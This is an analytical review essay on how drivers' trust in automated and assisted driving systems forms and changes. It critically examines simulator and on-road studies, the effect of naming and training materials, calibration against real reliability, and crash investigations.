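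Information about automated driving does not always change drivers' trust. In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence and Experience*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues had 28 young adults read two newspaper articles and watch a video about automated driving, all fairly neutral in tone. The participants then spent 45 minutes in a simulator, where they had to take over five times with six seconds' notice. Neither the media nor the drive significantly changed their average trust.

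The articles may have added little because the experimenters had already told everyone what the system could and could not do. Their effects could also have cancelled out, since one article dwelt on risks while the other described a nervous journalist who came to trust his prototype. All participants saw the same material, so there was no comparison group.

In that study, the women started out trusting the system less than the men, with averages of 4.45 and 5.30 on a seven-point scale. The gap was still 0.78 after the articles and video, but after the drive it was 0.34 and no longer significant. The drive seems to have narrowed the gap more than the articles and video did, though with only 14 people of each sex this is weak evidence.

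### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness studied the question on a real motorway. Their 90 drivers used the same Level 2 car, a Cadillac with its badges covered. Half knew its system as "DriveAssist" and half as "AutonoDrive". They learned about it from a printed guide, a video or a live demonstration, and answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles.

Both versions of the training contained the same essential safety information, and neither contained anything false. They differed in the system's name, the emphasis and the tone. The DriveAssist guide stressed the system's limits and showed a driver with her hands in her lap near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive guide stressed its capabilities and showed her smiling, with her hands behind her head. Because the name, emphasis and tone changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, although surveys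 that Singer and Jenness cite suggest that a name such as "Autopilot" affects expectations by itself.

All but two drivers understood that they had to watch the road throughout. The groups differed in what they thought the car could do.

| Questions about the car | Significant differences before the drive | Significant differences after the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Would it control its speed and stay in lane? | 7 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
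| Would it act to avoid a collision? | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| In which areas does it detect other vehicles? | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Would you do this while using it? | 4 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

In every case the AutonoDrive group was the more confident or the more willing. (Counting significant differences is a crude way to measure a gap, since a difference can drop out of the count by shrinking only slightly.)

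The gap in the second row closed because the DriveAssist drivers moved from a more accurate view of the system towards the AutonoDrive drivers' less accurate one. The system was not designed to avoid collisions, so the AutonoDrive drivers were overconfident, and the drive did not significantly change their answers to any of the eight questions. The DriveAssist drivers became more confident on five of them.

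Similarly, 27 per cent of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed before the drive that the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high, and 62 per cent believed this afterwards.

The route explains much of this. Very little went wrong on the wide, quiet motorway, and drivers can easily take half an hour of smooth driving as evidence that the car can cope with anything. In Beggiato and Krems's simulator, the cruise control did reach its limits, and drivers' understanding of it became more accurate. Drivers in both experiments learned from what they saw, but those on the motorway saw the car mostly in easy conditions.

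The drive changed almost nothing on the third row. Afterwards, 84 per cent of the DriveAssist group correctly answered that the system did not detect vehicles to the side, compared with 44 per cent of the AutonoDrive group. For vehicles behind, the figures were 89 and 69 per cent. A driver who never has to rely on the car to notice a lorry alongside gets no evidence about whether it would. Yet 42 per cent of the AutonoDrive group said after the drive that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, so some of these drivers may have doubted the name while keeping beliefs they had formed from it.

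Singer and Jenness also filmed where drivers put their hands and feet, in four two-minute samples. In the first sample, AutonoDrive drivers had both hands well away from the wheel 81 per cent of the time and DriveAssist drivers 61 per cent. The averages across all four samples were 88 and 77 per cent, which works out to about 90 and 82 per cent for the last three. The gap between the groups therefore fell from 20 points to about eight.

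The results for foot position were different. Over the whole drive, AutonoDrive drivers kept their feet off the pedals for 70 per cent of the time and DriveAssist drivers for 54 per cent (p = .013). The difference was not significant in the first sample (p = .136), so there is no indication that the effect was fading.

However, where drivers put their hands and feet may not be a good measure of trust here. The system allows hands-free driving, so a driver with her arms folded was not misusing it. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, a researcher raised his hands from the wheel with a flourish and then rested his arms far from it, while in the DriveAssist version he kept his hands close by. Participants may have partly copied what they saw. The same problem arose with the simulator drivers who held the wheel because their instructions told them to.

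At the far end of the route, the car handed back control without warning. Of the AutonoDrive drivers, 23 per cent took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6 per cent of the DriveAssist drivers. This resembles the slow takeovers in the German simulator, but the researchers' test used a four-second cutoff and found no significant difference (p = .22). A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, so nobody knows how long some of them would otherwise have waited.

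### Which effects wore off

Experience reduced the differences between groups on points where the drive supplied evidence. This happened on both of the longer routes, although the evidence was representative in the cruise control experiment and misleadingly good on the quiet motorway. Where the drive supplied no evidence, people's beliefs continued to depend on the information they were given beforehand. Agreement between the groups is therefore a poor test of calibration, because misleading evidence can also produce it.

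Most of the remaining differences can be explained without assuming that drivers were biased. A driver who still believes that the car can detect what is behind it, after a drive that never tested this, hasn't weighed any evidence unfairly. The idealised group's falling trust is harder to explain this way, because all three groups drove with the same system on the same road. The information this group received had a lasting effect, but not the kind that the argument about prior trust predicts, because high expectations led these drivers to trust the system less in the end.

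None of these experiments clearly shows behaviour that persists after a driver's opinion has been corrected. The German drivers differed in both reported trust and behaviour. The AutonoDrive drivers kept their hands and feet further from the controls, but they also still thought more highly of the car when they got out. The cruise control drivers changed their behaviour in a given situation after encountering the problem once.

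Nobody followed drivers long enough to rule such a case out. Körber and colleagues' participants drove for 17 minutes, and those on the American motorway for little more than half an hour. The three drives with adaptive cruise control add up to 168 kilometres, while trust took 185 kilometres to settle in the on-road study. Comparing a simulator with the road is imprecise, but even the longest of the experiments that varied what drivers knew may have ended before their trust stopped changing. In the idealised group, trust was still falling.

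## Drivers who start out trusting or distrusting, and the order of early experience

In the experiments with leaflets and videos, the researchers chose which participants would hear good things about the car. Ruth and Tom, like most drivers, formed their opinions in ordinary life. To study such opinions, researchers measure trust with a questionnaire before the drive, sort people into a trusting group and a distrusting group, and compare how the two groups respond to the same car.

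### What sorting leaves open

If researchers sort drivers by initial trust and the trusting half look at the road less, trust may be the reason, but the two halves may also differ in age, interest in gadgets or how carefully they drive any car. In *Do we trust automated vehicles?*, De Cet, Orsini and colleagues (2024) put 57 drivers in their twenties into a simulated Level 2 car. Those who reported more distracted and risky driving were less likely to take over in risky situations. Someone who texts at the wheel of an ordinary car will probably look away in an automated one too. If such people also tend to score higher on trust, a researcher who compares groups sorted by trust will mistake an effect of carelessness for an effect of trust.

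Random assignment avoids this problem by putting roughly equal numbers of careless drivers in both groups, which is why Körber and colleagues could attribute the extra collisions in their experiment to the introduction. If researchers instead sort drivers into groups, they can adjust afterwards for differences such as age or experience, but only for those they measured.

The group labels can also be misleading. Researchers usually split their volunteers at the median score, so a "distrustful" driver is only less trusting than others in the same study. When Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) split 61 drivers this way in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, the cutoff fell between 56 and 58 on a scale that runs to 100. Two drivers only two points apart could get opposite labels, while a driver who scored 10 would share a label with one who scored 56.

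Sorting drivers by their existing trust lets researchers study opinions that took years to form, which a leaflet cannot reproduce. It can also be enough for prediction. Someone designing a warning system mainly wants to know which drivers will be looking at a phone, and a trust score may help predict that even if trust is not the cause.

### Looking away and taking over

Two earlier simulator studies by the same French group recruited people for their high or low trust in automated driving. The first, *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour* (Manchon, Bueno and Navarro, 2022), compared 40 drivers. Drivers with high trust spent less time watching the road and more time on other activities. Trust rose in both groups, although critical situations could lower it temporarily.

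The second study, reported in *Calibration of Trust in Automated Driving* (Manchon, Bueno and Navarro, 2022), had 61 drivers, who each came for two sessions. The car drove smoothly for some and abruptly for others. Trust rose among both initially trusting and initially distrusting drivers, whichever way the car drove. After an unexpected takeover request, neither initial trust nor driving style detectably affected how well drivers took control.

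Trusting drivers looked away more in the first study but took over no worse in the second, perhaps because a takeover request prompts every driver to take control. Looking away could be more dangerous at Level 2, where drivers may get no such request.

*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a Korean simulator study, had a similar result. After practising for five minutes in a Level 3 car and filling in a trust questionnaire, 26 students drove through four takeover requests. Between requests they searched for target circles on a tablet. Reaction times did not differ between the more and less trusting halves (p = .743). However, the experimenters had told everyone to score as highly as possible on the tablet and to take over as quickly as possible when asked. Because wary and confident drivers had the same instructions, trust had little chance to affect what they did.

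According to the paper, takeovers might have slowed by up to about half a second. That figure compares the fourth takeover with the first across all 26 drivers, so it puts no limit on how much slower the trusting half might have been.

Drivers who reported more trust also found more circles per second (r = 0.43, p < .001). A correlation of that size among 26 people would give a p-value of about .03. The smaller reported value is consistent with treating 104 observations, four from each driver, as if they came from different people. The link may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value implies. Drivers may also have trusted the car more because they were doing well at the task.

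### How much of the gap closed

In the study by Manchon and colleagues that included a badly handled event, 61 drivers aged 21 to 64 rode in a simulated Level 4 car on a motorway for 35 minutes and could do whatever they liked. In the badly handled event, the lane markings disappeared for 350 metres, and the car zigzagged by up to 1.2 metres until it detected them again. It handled roadworks, a slow lorry and a deer well, and at the end of the drive it unexpectedly asked the driver to take over.

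Drivers who began with more trust gave higher ratings throughout the drive (p < .001). Each additional point of initial trust was associated with later ratings 0.46 points higher, and ratings rose by about 0.33 points per minute of driving. At these rates, a driver whose initial trust was 25 points lower than another's would need almost the whole drive to reach the rating the other gave at the start.

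Questionnaires from before and after the drive suggest that the groups moved closer together. The averages below combine the study's subgroups. (One published subgroup average, 94, must be a misprint, because three quarters of those drivers scored 90.5 or less. The other published figures imply about 86, which the table uses.)

| Group | Before the drive | After the drive | Expected from a general rise and regression to the mean |
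|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (33 drivers) | 73 | 82 | 85 |
| Distrusting (28 drivers) | 43 | 64 | 61 |
| Gap | 30 | 18 | 24 |

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people who get an extreme score on one test to get a less extreme one on the next. A trust score partly reflects mood or a misread question, so a group chosen for its low scores will include some people who were just having a bad day. They will score higher next time even if they have learned nothing from using the car, and some of the highest scorers will score lower for the same reason.

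The last column shows how much of the change regression to the mean could explain, assuming that everyone's trust rose by the same amount, about 14 points, and that scores before and after correlate at 0.8. Miller and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.79, between successive ratings of their household robot. Regression alone would then shrink the gap from 30 points to 24, half of the narrowing. It cannot explain why trust rose in both groups, because it would have lowered the trusting group's scores.

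The scale's upper limit could explain much of the remaining difference. A driver who starts at 90 can gain only ten points, and in five of the eight subgroups at least one driver finished at 100. On average, the trusting drivers started 27 points below the maximum and gained nine, while the distrusting drivers started 57 points below it and gained 21. Both groups gained roughly a third of the points available to them, so it isn't clear that the distrusting drivers learned more from the drive.

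The remaining 18-point gap needs no such adjustment, because nobody sorted the drivers by their final scores. It shows that a real difference in stated trust remained after 35 minutes of shared experience, but it doesn't show whether that difference would last a month.

Drivers with more initial trust also felt that they understood the car better, by 0.40 points for every point of trust. But in interviews afterwards, most drivers did not know why the car had zigzagged and were surprised to learn that it needed lane markings. The trusting drivers may have been more confident without understanding the car any better, so this result does not show that prior trust affects how people explain what they see.

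### A fault in the first minute

The French researchers could only sort drivers by trust, but they randomly assigned when the car would go wrong. Drivers reached the missing lane markings either one minute into the drive or near the end.

If a driver counts every event equally, the timing of a failure should not affect her final trust. Suppose she starts with α = 5 and β = 5 in the counting model and then sees 19 successes and one failure. Her trust ends at 24/30, or 0.80, whether the failure comes first or last. A forgetful driver, who judges the car mainly by recent events, should end up trusting it less if the failure comes late than if it comes early. If an early failure does more lasting harm to trust, either it counts for more than later events or it changes how the driver sees them.

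Manchon and colleagues conclude that the early fault did lasting harm to trust. Drivers who experienced it gave higher trust ratings six minutes later, but their ratings did not rise any further as the car continued to drive well. Drivers who experienced the fault late gained trust steadily until it happened. However, the ratings given during the drive are weak evidence for an effect of order. The second group had not yet seen a fault for most of that time, so even drivers who kept an accurate count of faults would have trusted the car more in that group.

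A strip of coloured warning lights around the cabin turned orange when the car detected a problem. For half the drivers, the strip sometimes turned orange without a problem or failed to react to one. Among drivers with dependable lights, those who met the fault late gave ratings averaging 7.65 points higher over the whole drive. The timing of the fault made no clear difference among drivers with undependable lights.

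The final questionnaire is a fairer test, because by then both groups had seen the same events. Average trust rose from 59 to 70 in the group with the early fault and from 60 to 77 in the group with the late one. Given the spread of the scores, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The difference between early and late faults, however, is concentrated among the distrusting drivers, who gained 14 points after an early fault and 27 after a late one. The trusting drivers gained about nine either way. The researchers had predicted that an early fault would matter more to drivers with little trust. But there were only 14 distrusting drivers in each condition, and the trusting drivers may have been too near the top of the scale for a difference to show. Still, the pattern makes sense for someone like Tom, who expects the car to fail and sees it zigzag in the first minute.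 Since he doesn't know that worn lane markings caused it, he can't limit his distrust to roads that have them.

In the Ulm group's study, a malfunction halfway through a drive lowered trust only briefly. Manchon and colleagues suggest that trust can recover after a fault if drivers have already seen the car perform well. But the Ulm car stopped safely, whereas the car in Manchon and colleagues' study swerved, so the timing of the fault may not be the only reason trust recovered in the Ulm study.

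### The better car first, or the worse one

A driver's first experience may be a whole drive rather than a single fault. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, 2016), 20 people tried two versions of an automated car, for half an hour each, in a large motion simulator. The more capable version handled a work zone, missing lane lines and a sharp curve by itself, and signalled the driver to take over only for a slow vehicle ahead and the motorway exit. The less capable version signalled the driver to take over in all five situations. Half the participants drove the more capable version first, and half drove the less capable one first.

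The order had no detectable effect on how comfortable people said they felt, which the researchers used as a stand-in for trust. But people were so comfortable that an effect would have been hard to detect. On a scale from 1 (very comfortable) to 7, average ratings for different kinds of driver and event were between 1.2 and 2.8. A conference paper on the experiment, also by Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, reports that the order also had no detectable effect on how quickly people responded to takeover requests.

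People who had started with the better car did take slightly longer to answer the comfort question when it appeared on a screen. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that these drivers were more absorbed in their quiz game, which might reflect greater trust. Their analysis treats 320 answers from 20 people as independent, so its very small p-value overstates the certainty. Drivers also steered less steadily the first time they took over at the missing lane lines than the second time, but practice could explain that without any change in trust.

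Schwarz, Gaspar and Brown (2019) later wrote about what appears to be the same experiment in *The effect of reliability on drivers' trust and behavior in conditional automation*. They conclude that trust formed in the first drive affected behaviour in the second, more strongly in older drivers and most strongly in older women. "Older" seems to mean 26 to 55, and that group had only about five women, two or three in each order. One unusual driver could produce a difference between groups that small.

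As in Ayoub and colleagues' takeover experiment, earlier experience affected drivers' behaviour but not what they said. The researchers chose the order here, so carelessness or age is less likely to explain the difference than in a study that sorted drivers into groups. But nearly everyone answered at one end of the comfort scale, so it could not have shown much difference even if the two groups had felt quite differently about the car.

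*The first impression counts* (2019) used both a driving simulator and a test track to study how trust and acceptance develop. Its title also reflects the idea that early encounters matter most. On a test track, people experience real motion and at least some real risk, which may affect their first impression.

### Trust in machines and trust in people

In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) looked for links between initial trust and several kinds of behaviour. They tested 30 male students, aged 20 on average, who had never used automated driving or driver assistance. Each first drove a simulated Level 4 car, then drove manually, then supervised a Level 2 car. He had to brake if the automation did not handle an obstacle.

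The men's initial trust was not reliably related to their reaction times, to how well they told real hazards from false alarms, or to how much they looked at the instruments. The correlations were 0.01, −0.10 and −0.03. A sample of 30 people is too small to rule out a moderate link.

They also concern differences between the two automated cars, such as how much faster a man braked at Level 2 than at Level 4. If trust slowed his braking by the same amount in both, the difference would not reveal it. The result therefore shows only that trust did not detectably predict how men's behaviour changed between levels. Trusting men may still have behaved differently from distrusting ones within each level.

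The men also answered a questionnaire about how much they trust other people. Those who scored higher slowed down more at Level 2 compared with manual driving (B = 0.60, p = .035). Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency" and suggest that these men treated the car as a teammate and left the work to it, although they had reported trusting automation less than the others did.

One correlation is weak support for that conclusion. It was one of 36 between the questionnaires and the measures of behaviour, of which four were significant and about two would be expected by chance. A rank-based version, which is less sensitive to a few unusual people, was not significant. The size of the effect is also doubtful. If B means 0.60 seconds for each standard deviation of trust in people, it is too large for the published spread of reaction times, which would allow 0.37 seconds at most.

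The men may have braked slowly at Level 2 because they were waiting to be sure they needed to brake, rather than because they were complacent. In manual driving, they braked at all 20 obstacles, so they had no decision to make. At Level 2, they braked about eight times in 20 and lost points for braking unnecessarily.

The directions of the links are also odd. More neurotic men reported more trust in other people, and men with more trust in people had less trust in the automation. Both results would be less surprising if high questionnaire scores meant distrust of people. In that case, the men who braked slowly would be those who trusted people least, but the paper doesn't establish what high scores meant.

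Everyone drove the three versions in the same order, with Level 2 last. Tang and colleagues adjusted for trial order but accept that fatigue or practice could still have affected the results. If men who trust others also tire faster in a laboratory, that difference would appear in the last block. The displays also differed, with a tablet at Level 2 and a projection on the windscreen at Level 4. The researchers note that they measured the men's traits without changing them, so the links cannot show cause. Even if the results are solid, findings from 30 young men with 18 months of driving experience might not apply to a 50-year-old woman who has used cruise control for years.

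### Whether the starting gap lasts

Evidence that experience closes the gap between trusting and distrusting drivers comes mainly from trust ratings. In *From Overtrust to Distrust*, the less trusting students gained 1.37 points on a seven-point scale by the third takeover, and the more trusting ones gained 0.69. The experimenters sorted the students with the same questionnaire they then used to track them, so regression to the mean must account for some of the narrowing. They could easily have avoided this by giving the questionnaire twice before the drive, sorting students by the first score and measuring change from the second. They also measured "initial" trust after a practice drive that included a takeover, so some of the convergence may have happened by then.

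Trust doesn't always rise with experience either. In the experiment by De Cet and colleagues, trust fell after the drive, and it fell most among people who had taken over. The car would have avoided every collision without help, but drivers who took over, like Tom at the worn paint, didn't see that. Having to take over may have lowered their trust, or they may have taken over because they had already lost it. Either way, a gap between wary and confident drivers could widen with experience if the wary ones take over more often.

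Evidence that the gap persists is also limited. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, Chen, Huang and Zhang surveyed 204 people about careful and aggressive automated cars. The differences between people with low, medium and high initial trust remained for both kinds of car. But because this was a questionnaire, it shows persistence across kinds of car, not over time. Someone who tends to give high ratings regardless of the question would also appear persistently trusting.

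How a car drives may affect drivers' trust more than their earlier opinion of it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, found that an aggressive simulated car lowered trust compared with normal driving, while a hesitant one did not detectably do so (p = .77). They measured initial trust but did not group people by it, and 13 participants would have been too few for that to reveal much. Their results suggest that two drivers are more likely to both change their opinion of a car if it frightens them than if it only hesitates.

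The evidence that initial differences in stated trust persist is stronger than the evidence that they disappear, at least over half an hour. In the French data, more than half of the original gap remained at the end, and regression to the mean and the scale's upper limit could explain much of the narrowing. The best evidence on behaviour is that trusting drivers watch the road less, although comparing drivers grouped by their existing trust can't show whether trust is the reason.

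The results from the Korean students come closest to showing whether stated trust and behaviour change together. The gap in their trust ratings narrowed, while the gap in their tablet scores hardly changed from the first takeover to the fourth (p = .998 for a change). This pattern would be expected if behaviour persisted after stated trust had adjusted. But the gap in tablet scores was not significant to begin with (p = .125), and the scores also depend on how quickly a person can find circles.

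## When learned trust does not match the car's real reliability

Two drivers could trust a car equally and both trust it too much or too little. Most experiments on initial trust compare drivers with one another, so they can't reveal a mistake that all the drivers share. Finding such a mistake requires testing what the car can do, which depends on the road, the weather and the software.

### Why a car has no single reliability figure

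Suppose a hypothetical car handles 999 out of 1,000 stretches of motorway in dry weather, but only 900 out of 1,000 in heavy rain. If Ruth does 5 per cent of her driving in heavy rain and the rest in dry weather, the car will fail on about one stretch in 168. If Tom does half of his driving in heavy rain, the same car will fail on about one stretch in 20. Any car whose performance varies with conditions will be more reliable for some owners than for others.

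*Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?* (Walker, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) defines reliability as the probability that a system performs as its designers expect in a defined environment. However, designers may expect very little. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) notes that Volvo warned in the manuals for its 2016 models that Pilot Assist, which combines cruise control with lane keeping, could not detect pedestrians, cyclists, animals or motorcycles. If such a car approaches a cyclist without slowing, it is performing as its designers expected, but the driver still has to brake. It is more useful to judge a driver's trust against how often the car handles each kind of situation without her help.

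A single trust score doesn't show how a driver's trust varies between situations, and there is no rule for converting a score of five out of seven into a reliability percentage. High trust can also be appropriate for a car that often fails. *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022) cites work by Khastgir and colleagues in which people trusted even poorly performing systems if they understood the systems' limits. Researchers use the term "resolution" for the ability to distinguish situations a car handles well from those it doesn't.

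### Nine situations, rated by engineers and drivers

Walker, Steinke and colleagues compared trust and reliability scenario by scenario. They studied a small Renault Twizy that a Dutch research programme was converting to Level 4 automation. Three of the programme's engineers looked at drawings of nine urban scenarios and rated from 1 to 5 how reliably the finished car would handle each. Then 62 students and university employees, none of whom had used an automated car, experienced the same scenarios in a simulator. The simulation paused just before each scenario, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car could handle it.

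| Scenario | Drivers' median | Engineers' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 3 | 4 | Undertrust |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 4 | Undertrust |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 | Undertrust |
| Junction | 4 | 3 | Overtrust |
| Uphill road | 5 | 4 | Overtrust |
| Obstacle, curve, car and roundabout | 4 in each | 4 in each | No significant difference |

Across all nine scenarios, the drivers' medians average 3.8 and the engineers' average 3.9. Trust was miscalibrated in five scenarios, but these two averages alone would suggest that calibration was almost perfect. At the junction, most drivers expected the car to cross safely, while the engineers worried that it might not detect a crossing lorry.

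The four apparent matches are only partly reassuring. For the roundabout, the published median and spread imply that the engineers gave ratings of 1, 4 and 5. One engineer thought the car could not handle a roundabout safely and another thought it would do so perfectly, so it isn't clear what the drivers' trust should have matched. Individual drivers' trust also typically differed from the average by about a point, which is as large as any gap between the two medians.

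The engineers were also predicting how a car would behave once they had finished it. Walker and colleagues accept that its objective reliability was unknown, and people may well be too optimistic about a machine they are building. The study therefore shows that drivers' trust was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the engineers' predictions warranted, but the labels "overtrust" and "undertrust" are only accurate if the engineers were right.

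The drivers' general trust in automated cars rose during the session, from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale. They had watched the car approach nine difficult situations but had not seen it handle any of them.

### Moderate trust in a cruise control that failed every day

In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues varied the reliability of adaptive cruise control in a simulator. Fifteen students used it for five minutes a day over ten days. It always worked for five of them, malfunctioned on half of the days for another five, and malfunctioned every day for the last five, making the car accelerate suddenly once it passed 50 mph.

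Trust in the dependable system rose from moderate to "quite high" over the first week. The group whose system failed every day gave a median rating of "moderate" on all ten days. The group whose system failed on half of the days also gave mostly moderate ratings. Kazi and colleagues consider both groups' trust inappropriately high and describe the result for the worst system as automation bias.

The questionnaire can explain part of this. The score averaged ten items, including one on people's confidence in their own ratings and one on their trust in the display. Someone who was certain that the system was useless but its display was accurate would score 5 on those two items and 1 on the other eight, for an average of 1.8. That is higher than it should be but still well below the moderate score of 3.

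The label "0% reliable" also exaggerates how bad the system was, because it refers to days with a malfunction. The cruise control may have worked normally until the car reached 50 mph, and a student could reasonably have given it some credit for that.

The flat ratings are harder to explain, because a student who began with high hopes and learned slowly should have trusted the system less on day ten than on day one. With only five people in each group, though, the median can hide changes in individual ratings. The groups differed significantly only on day seven, and with ten separate tests, that one result may be due to chance. The experiment offers some evidence that people can keep moderate trust in a bad system for days, but little evidence of how common this is.

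### A first drive in a real Level 2 car

Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues had employees of the Dutch road authority drive Teslas, Mercedes and Volvos. None of them had been in a Level 2 car before. Each person drove for about 20 minutes and was a passenger for the rest of the session. They rated their trust in 12 situations before the session, straight afterwards and two weeks later. The analysis covers the 106 people who answered all three times.

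Before the drive, participants seem to have expected too much of the cars in some situations and too little in others. Afterwards, their trust in the cars to handle a vehicle braking hard ahead rose from 3.49 to 4.04 out of 5, and all the cars could do this. Trust fell from 3.63 to 2.81 for motorway curves, where the cars sometimes strayed out of the lane, and from 2.69 to 2.20 for a deer running across the road, which none of them could detect. Trust rose significantly in two situations and fell in five. The average across all 12 situations fell by only about 0.2, so a questionnaire on general trust would not have shown most of these changes.

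This is the most encouraging result on calibration from real roads, but the drive itself may not have caused it. The session began with a talk about partial automation, and an expert in the front passenger seat explained the car's functions. No driver encountered a deer, heavy rain or darkness during the session, yet trust in the car fell for all three. Drivers may have reasonably inferred from the curves that the car would also struggle in these situations, or somebody may have told them so.

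Some of the changes may not have been improvements. The researchers count lower trust at night as better calibration, but they didn't test how the cars performed in the dark, so the drop could equally be new undertrust. One question had no right answer, because only the Mercedes could adapt to a lower speed limit and people who had driven two makes had to give a single rating for "the system".

Two weeks later, some of the learning had faded. Trust in the car's ability to keep its lane and distance was no longer significantly above its starting level, and trust in its ability to handle heavy rain was no longer significantly below its starting level. The changes in trust for curves and deer lasted.

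### A steering conflict every 19 seconds

Stapel and colleagues had 30 people drive a 2020 Toyota Corolla for about an hour on public roads near Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with its driver support. The steering support only nudges the car towards the middle of the lane, and the driver has to do the rest of the steering. Drivers steered against the support 3.1 times a minute.

The drivers did not trust the automation any less as a result. On the questionnaire, trust went from 66 to 72 per cent of the scale among people new to automation and from 62 to 61 per cent among experienced users, but neither change was significant. Drivers who had more conflicts did not report less trust either.

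The drivers' other answers suggest that they had not ignored the evidence, since few agreed that the automation always acted appropriately. Drivers also kept a foot on or over the pedals for about two thirds of the time that the cruise control was on. A steering conflict isn't necessarily a failure, since it only means that the driver wanted to follow a different line from the system's. Stapel and colleagues suspect that the constant small disagreements showed people how limited the system was, though their experiment did not test this. Toyota funded the research and employed one of the three researchers, which is a reason to repeat the study before treating their favourable verdict on the car as settled.

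An experimenter asked drivers every 40 seconds to rate their trust in the automation and, separately, in the situation. With the automation on, they trusted the situation more (84 versus 75 per cent). Busier roads lowered trust in the situation but had no detectable effect on trust in the automation. A researcher who asked only "How much do you trust this?" could therefore mistake drivers' worry about traffic, or confidence in their own driving, for their opinion of the car.

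The Corolla study also has the clearest example of how undertrust can put drivers at risk. When people drove manually on quiet motorways, they came within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle ahead about 81 times an hour, compared with 11 times with the cruise control on. On busier motorways, the rate fell from 66 to 42 with the system on. The experimenters had set a generous gap of 1.8 seconds, however, and owners might choose a shorter one. People rarely signalled that they felt at risk when they were this close, although many found the signalling device hard to use while driving. They also said they were less comfortable using the system in unstable traffic. Drivers who switch it off there lose protection against a danger they hardly notices, so they have little chance of discovering their mistake.

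### New owners after six months

Unlike these studies, *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed people who used their own cars for months. With support from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, the researchers recruited 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, and analysed the answers of 37. Six times in six months, the owners answered the same questions about what the system does, where it fails and how confident they were in their answers. None of the questions were about trust, so the results concern the owners' mental models.

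Scores rose from 69 to 75 per cent, a change that could be due to chance (p = .08). Confidence rose from 71 to 84 per cent, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly everyone knew from the start what the system was for. Knowledge of its limits was much weaker, at 58 per cent in the first week and 66 per cent in the last.

The researchers then sorted owners into four groups by their final scores. They report that the two groups with weak knowledge did not improve, and that one of them became much more confident. Subtracting the published changes from the final scores gives each group's starting scores.

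| Group at six months | Owners | Knowledge, first and last test | Confidence, first and last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong knowledge, confident | 10 | 75 → 91 | 74 → 94 |
| Strong knowledge, less confident | 8 | 63 → 88 | 72 → 75 |
| Weak knowledge, confident | 12 | 71 → 67 | 71 → 90 |
| Weak knowledge, less confident | 7 | 63 → 52 | 62 → 71 |

The second and fourth groups started with the same score, so the study does not show that people who know little at first fail to learn. Sorting people by their last test also produces some of this pattern through regression to the mean.

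The third group's results are still worrying, because the sorting doesn't explain where these owners ended up. After six months, 12 of the 37 owners were getting about a third of the test wrong, while their average confidence was between "moderate" and "high". Most of the questions were true-or-false, and guessing would get about half of those right. The confidence and test scores aren't directly comparable, since "moderate" confidence on every question counts as 75%.

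It is uncertain whether weak knowledge made these owners less safe. Twenty-seven of the 37 later drove a simulator in which the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, roadworks and a car at the edge of the lane. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they reacted. When the researchers added people from an earlier experiment, some well trained and some barely trained, higher scores went with faster reactions in all three situations. The larger sample and wider range of knowledge may have revealed a real link, but the training could also have affected reactions in ways the test doesn't measure.

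### Why ordinary driving may not correct a driver

Most trips contain few situations that would expose a driver's wrong belief about the system. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, tested drivers in four simulator sessions, about a week apart. Each drive included five situations at the limits of the system. Even so, the "Regular" group needed until the fourth session to understand the system as well as the "Enhanced" group did after the first. An owner may drive for months without meeting five such situations, so she could take much longer to learn the system's limits.

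Drivers can also misread what they do see. In the study by Kazi and colleagues, a third of the diagrams that students drew of the cruise control included a crash-avoidance function, although the manual said the system had none. The students explained that the car had slowed down behind other vehicles, but it had done so only to keep the distance they had set. From the driver's seat, keeping a distance looks very much like avoiding a crash, so each uneventful mile seemed to confirm the mistake.

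Even a collision did not always correct the students' belief that the car had a crash-avoidance function. Some wrote in their diaries that it had malfunctioned, although the collision was strong evidence that it did not exist. In the counting model, they would have correctly recorded a failure but attributed it to a function the car did not have. They could then expect that function to work the next day.

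### What crashes and surveys show

In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and concluded that the car did too little to keep drivers engaged. In many of the crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard well before the impact. That October, the agency began investigating crashes involving Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system in conditions such as sun glare and fog, where a system's reliability may be quite different from what its owner has learned on clear days.

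A late reaction to a visible hazard is good evidence that the driver wasn't paying attention, but much weaker evidence that the driver trusted the car, because drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones. To attribute a crash to overtrust, an investigator would need to know what the driver believed the car would do and whether they would have looked away without that belief.

Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, had used Full Self-Driving for years before a recent crash. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he wrongly assumed that the system was on, bent down to pick up his phone, and veered into oncoming traffic. The crash is not evidence about the system's reliability, because the system was off. His immediate mistake was thinking it was on, and even a driver with perfectly calibrated trust can make that mistake.

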